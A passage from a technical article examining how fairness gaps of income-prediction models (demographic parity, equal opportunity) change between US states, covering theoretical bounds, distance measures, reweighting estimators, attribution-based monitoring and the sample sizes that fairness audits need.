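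target rate − source rate = Cov(ω(X), Ŷ)

The rate rises if people who receive a "yes" become more common and falls if they become rarer. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no prediction with a positive rate of β has a standard deviation of √(β(1 − β)). Adding the largest possible changes for two groups gives the theorem:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √(β(1 − β) · Var(ω)), summed over the two groups

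A group's bound is highest when its positive rate is near 50%, because √(β(1 − β)) is 0.5 at a rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. If a model predicts "no" for 99% of a group, most changes in the group's make-up replace one "no" with another. A low bound therefore doesn't show that a model is good. Puerto Rico's model would have a low bound, and had small gaps, largely because it labels almost everyone a low earner.

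The earlier example of managers, technicians and clerks shows how tight the bound can be. After the correction, the model predicted "yes" for group B's managers and technicians, who were 60% of the group, and the source state had no gap. Group A has the same mix of jobs everywhere, so only group B adds to the bound.

| Group B's managers, technicians, clerks in the target state | Var(ω) | Largest gap allowed by the theorem | Actual gap |
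|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 60 | 0.2 | 22 points | 20 points |
| 20, 60, 20 | 0.2 | 22 points | 20 points |
| 60, 20, 20 | 1.0 | 49 points | 20 points |

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for covariate shift, but the calculation doesn't use anyone's income, so this bound also holds when pay differs between the states.

A developer with no local records does not know Var(ω) and has to assume a limit for it. The variance can be very large for real census records, because the ten features include hundreds of occupations and few people share a complete record. Suppose that 1% of a group have features that are 20 times as common in the target state, and that the mix of features in the rest of the group stays the same. With a positive rate of 50%, the theorem allows the rate to change by about 95 points, although it could really change by no more than ten. If some people in the target state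 have features that never appear together in the source records, the theorem gives no limit.

For a group base-rate shift, the bound is simpler:

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ (largest change in base rate) × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

In the earlier example where one group's base rate rose by ten points and the other's fell by ten, the bound of 10 points equaled the gap that appeared. When both base rates fell by 23 points, the bound was 23 points but the gap was under five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too pessimistic when both groups' rates move in the same direction. That is probably the usual case, since a poorer state tends to have fewer high earners in every group.

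One paper calculates a bound for equal opportunity under covariate shift by finding the lowest and highest true positive rate each group could have, then taking the largest difference these allow between groups. To find those extremes, it treats a group's mix of features as a vector and limits how far that vector can move. The paper describes the resulting formula as hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with real changes in the census data. They trained linear models to predict income and tried many combinations of separate thresholds for men and women. They tested some models on another state's data from the same year, and others on data from the same state, training on 2014 and testing on 2018. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some combinations of thresholds. The equal opportunity bound was higher than the real gap, as it should be,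 and was closest to it for the more accurate models. For changes over time, the base-rate bound on demographic parity was too high but of the right order of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues chose between the covariate and base-rate bounds using the statistical test described earlier, which needs incomes from both populations, so a developer with no local data cannot run it. They also warn that the two bounds cannot simply be combined when both kinds of shift occur, and most pairs of states probably differ in both ways.

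*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) takes a related approach based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records would have to move to turn one population into another. Unlike ω, this distance stays finite when the new population includes new kinds of people. In one experiment on home-equity credit data, the researchers drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine, and calculated the worst fairness gap across all populations within a small distance of the sample. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset. Because the samples came from that same dataset, the experiment shows protection against sampling noise but not against a change of state. A developer taking a model from California to Mississippi would need to allow for a much larger distance, and could not tell how large from Californian records.

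### Similar states and fair states

It is harder to determine whether unlabelled local records reveal anything about a model's errors than to assess demographic parity. Ghodsi and colleagues tried to do so by measuring how similar the states are, reasoning that a model should behave better in a state that resembles its training data.

They used maximum mean discrepancy, which converts each record into a list of numbers φ(x), averages the lists within each state, and measures the distance between the two averages:

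MMD² = ‖average of φ(x) in state 1 − average of φ(x) in state 2‖²

With a rich enough φ, any difference between two distributions produces a difference between their averages of φ(x). Ghodsi and colleagues used the simplest version, the linear kernel, in which φ(x) is the features themselves, so it compares only their means. Two states with an average age of 42 would look identical in age, even if one had far more workers under 25 and over 60. The result also depends on the units. The survey codes occupations as four-digit numbers, and if the analysis treated those codes as quantities, differences in them would far outweigh differences in age or working hours. Ghodsi and colleagues do not explain how they scaled the features.

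Ghodsi and colleagues concluded that a model's performance depends on how similar its training and target states are, but their figures for three states do not fit this well. The table lists each state's total distance from all the other places, its equalized-odds gap, and two figures from their state-by-state data.

| State | Total distance from the others | Equalized-odds gap | High earners | Black workers |
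|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina (closest) | 1.81 | 0.351 | 35% | 8,363 |
| Idaho (median) | 3.00 | 0.173 | 30% | 48 |
| Massachusetts (farthest) | 17.72 | 0.305 | 50% | 2,199 |

North Carolina most resembles the other states but has the largest gap of the three, so anyone who chose it for its similarity would have chosen the worst one. Massachusetts is almost ten times as distant and has a slightly smaller gap. Three states are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, and Idaho's figure could be badly off if it depends on 48 Black workers.

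The ratio of low to high earners, which the paper adds in a wider comparison, seems more informative than the distance. Besides Montana and Missouri, the states where the corrected national model had unusually large gaps between White and Black people include Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. In all six, between 28% and 34% of workers are high earners, compared with about 40% nationally. A low share of high earners is still an unreliable warning sign, because Idaho and West Virginia have similarly few and are not on the list. But it is easy to check, since the Census Bureau publishes income tables for every state.

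A distance calculated on everyone together can also miss changes in a small group. Black workers are 7.84% of the records in Ohio. If another state had the same racial mix and differed from Ohio only in the features of its Black workers, the overall average would differ by 7.84% of the difference in the Black workers' average, and the squared distance would be 0.6% of the squared distance for Black workers alone. A developer interested in racial gaps should compare each group separately.

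However, no refinement of the distance can detect a conditional shift, nor can any other method that uses only unlabelled records and a fixed model. Two target states could have residents with identical features but different pay. The model would make the same predictions in both, so any measure calculated from the features and predictions would be the same, even though the true positive rates could differ widely.

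### Estimating errors without outcomes

Estimating errors from unlabelled records therefore requires an assumption about outcomes or outside information about them, such as a published base rate. A base rate can occasionally show that a model is bad. If 51% of a group are high earners and the model predicts "yes" for only 5% of the group, it can identify at most 5/51 of the high earners, so its true positive rate is below 10%. But if the model predicts "yes" for 40% of a group with a base rate of 40%, its true positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

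If the states differ only in each group's base rate, a developer can calculate exact figures for the new state. The base rates that Asiaee and Aryan estimate when setting thresholds would also let a developer check predictive parity, by calculating each group's precision. In the earlier example, 38% of a group received a "yes", the estimated base rate was 30% and the true positive rate was 80%. Of every 100 people in the group, 24 are therefore high earners who received a "yes", so precision is 24/38, or 63%. This figure is wrong if the states also differ in another way.

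Most methods assume something closer to covariate shift and reweight the source records. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, divide each feature, and the model's own score, into ten ranges. They then choose weights for the source records so that the weighted share of people in every range matches the target state. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method picks the one closest to equal weights:

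weight of record i = exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(ξ · Φ(xⱼ)), summed over all source records j

Φ(x) records which ranges a person falls into, and the method adjusts the numbers in ξ until the shares match. It then estimates the error in the target state as the weighted average error on the source records.

They tested the method on the income task with pairs of states and years from 2014 to 2018. With XGBoost models, it correctly warned of a higher error in 97.8% of the pairs where the error rose, compared with 61% to 84% for three rival methods. In pairs where the error rose by 24 to 34 percentage points, its estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, and the rivals' by 16 to 19. (Error here means the distance between the predicted probability and the true outcome.)

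The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks. The error rose by at least four points in every pair, so a method that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%, and false alarms were impossible. A second experiment, with linear models, is more informative because the error fell in some pairs. In that experiment, the method detected 96.3% of the increases with no false alarms, while the competing methods detected none.

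The increases are also surprisingly large, reaching 44 points for XGBoost, whereas the worst loss of accuracy on the income task in Liu and colleagues' tables was below 13. The reason for this gap is unclear, but the gap means the results are mainly about spotting drastic failures, not the losses of four or five points that are typical between states. The source data also appear to have included a tenth of the target population's records along with their outcomes, which a developer with only unlabelled records would not have.

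A theorem in the paper limits the estimate's error, but the limit is not much use for incomes. Even when the features match perfectly, the estimate can be off by as much as the lowest sum of error rates that any single model can achieve across the two places. Good income models are wrong for about 20% of people in each place, so the limit would be around 40 percentage points. Amoukou and colleagues say that no reweighting method can be expected to give reliable estimates if the two populations are incompatible.

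The experiments measured overall error, but a developer could reweight one group at a time to estimate its true positive rate. In the earlier example of covariate shift, managers were 40% of group 2 in the source state and 20% in the target state. Counting each source manager as half a person and each other worker as four-thirds gives 16 high-earning managers and 16 other high earners. The model classifies only the managers correctly, so the estimate is 50%, which matches the true rate in the target state. In the example where the managers' pay changed instead, the features stayed the same, so all the weights would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 73%, although the true figure was 63%.

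The width of the error margin is another problem. The November 2026 version of *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* estimates each state's share of high earners from another state's records and local features. Its authors, Jin and Rothenhäusler, found that confidence intervals based on covariate shift alone missed the true share too often, because state samples are large and the intervals were therefore very narrow. Their model treats part of the difference between states as random and adds a term for it:

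variance of the difference between two states' averages ≈ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²) × Var(Y)

With 20,000 records from each state and 40% high earners, sampling error alone gives a margin of about one percentage point either way. If δ² is 0.001, the margin is about 3.2 points, and more records would hardly reduce it. The wider intervals were better but still missed the true value too often for several states. One likely reason is that the method estimates δ from the features and assumes that the relationship between features and pay varies by a corresponding amount. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption.

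### Monitoring what the model does

Some methods look for changes in how a model reaches its predictions instead of estimating its errors. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) covers the stage after a model has made predictions about new people but before anyone has acted on them, when accuracy and equal opportunity often cannot be calculated. The thesis works out how much each feature contributed to each prediction and compares these contributions between the training data and the new data. This can be more sensitive than comparing the features themselves, because changes in features the model does not use do not affect the comparison.

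The thesis also proposes a fairness test called equal treatment, which needs no outcome data. A second model predicts people's group from how much each feature contributed to the original model's prediction for them, and the original model fails if the second does better than chance. Because the contributions add up to the prediction, a model that truly passes also gives both groups the same distribution of scores. The reverse is not true, since a model can fail even when both groups receive a "yes" at the same rate, for example if one group tends to receive it because of long hours and the other because of education.

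When a group's rate of positive predictions changes, *ShapShift* calculates how much each branch of a decision tree contributed to the change. Suppose a model predicts "yes" for managers and for other workers with a degree. In the source state, 30% of a group are managers and 40% of the others have a degree, so 58% receive a "yes". In the target state, both figures are 20%, so the rate is 36%. If the share of managers changes first, it accounts for 6 points of the 22-point drop, but if it changes second, it accounts for 8. The method averages over the possible orders, attributing 7 points to managers and 15 to degrees. For larger models, it uses a single tree as an approximation and reports how much of the change remains unexplained.

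Running this separately for Black and White workers would help a developer understand a demographic parity gap in a new state. It would not show whether the predictions are right, and none of these monitors would detect that the same jobs paid less there.

### How many outcomes an audit needs

Testing equal opportunity properly requires income records for people in the target state, and a lender entering a new market might have to collect them.

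The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of high earners needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true positive rates and d is the gap between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. For rates near 0.65, the part in square brackets is about 0.455. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 1,430 high earners in each group, and detecting a ten-point gap takes about 360. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people.

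When one group is much larger than the other, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which needs only about half as many people as each group would if they were equal in size. The last column of the table counts the places with enough Black high earners in the 2019 records that Ghodsi and colleagues tabulated. The number of Black high earners is estimated by applying each state's overall share of high earners to its Black workers. The share among Black workers is usually lower, so the real counts are probably lower too.

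| Gap to detect | High earners per group, equal groups | Black high earners, if White ones are very numerous | Places with enough, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,430 | 715 | 21 |
| 10 points | 360 | 180 | 33 |

In 28 of the 51 places, that year's file has fewer than 1,430 Black workers across all incomes. Combining survey years helps in states such as Arkansas or Kentucky, where each year's file has roughly 430 to 440 Black high earners on the same assumption. It would not be enough in Montana, which has about six Black high earners in the file. Because the file covers about 1% of the population, the whole state may have only around 650, fewer than the 715 needed to detect a five-point gap.

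An audit that finds no significant gap does not show that the model is fair, because an audit with 80% power would miss one in five real gaps of the size it was designed to detect and a larger share of smaller ones. An auditor who wants evidence that the gap is below five points has to test the hypothesis that it is at least five points and reject it. If the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 1,560 high earners in each group for an 80% chance of rejecting that hypothesis, or about 780 in the smaller group if the other is very large.

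Demographic parity is easier to audit because it counts every member of a group, whatever they earn. When positive rates are near 40% and White workers are very numerous, detecting a five-point gap requires records for about 750 Black workers. In one year's records, 32 of the 51 places have that many.

A small local sample can help make a model more accurate but be of little use for testing its fairness. Liu and colleagues found that 250 local records improved models trained on Californian data when they were used in Puerto Rico. In Mississippi, which has the largest Black population share of any state, 250 randomly chosen workers would include about 75 Black workers, of whom perhaps 21 would be high earners. If the model recognised 65% of those 21, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.
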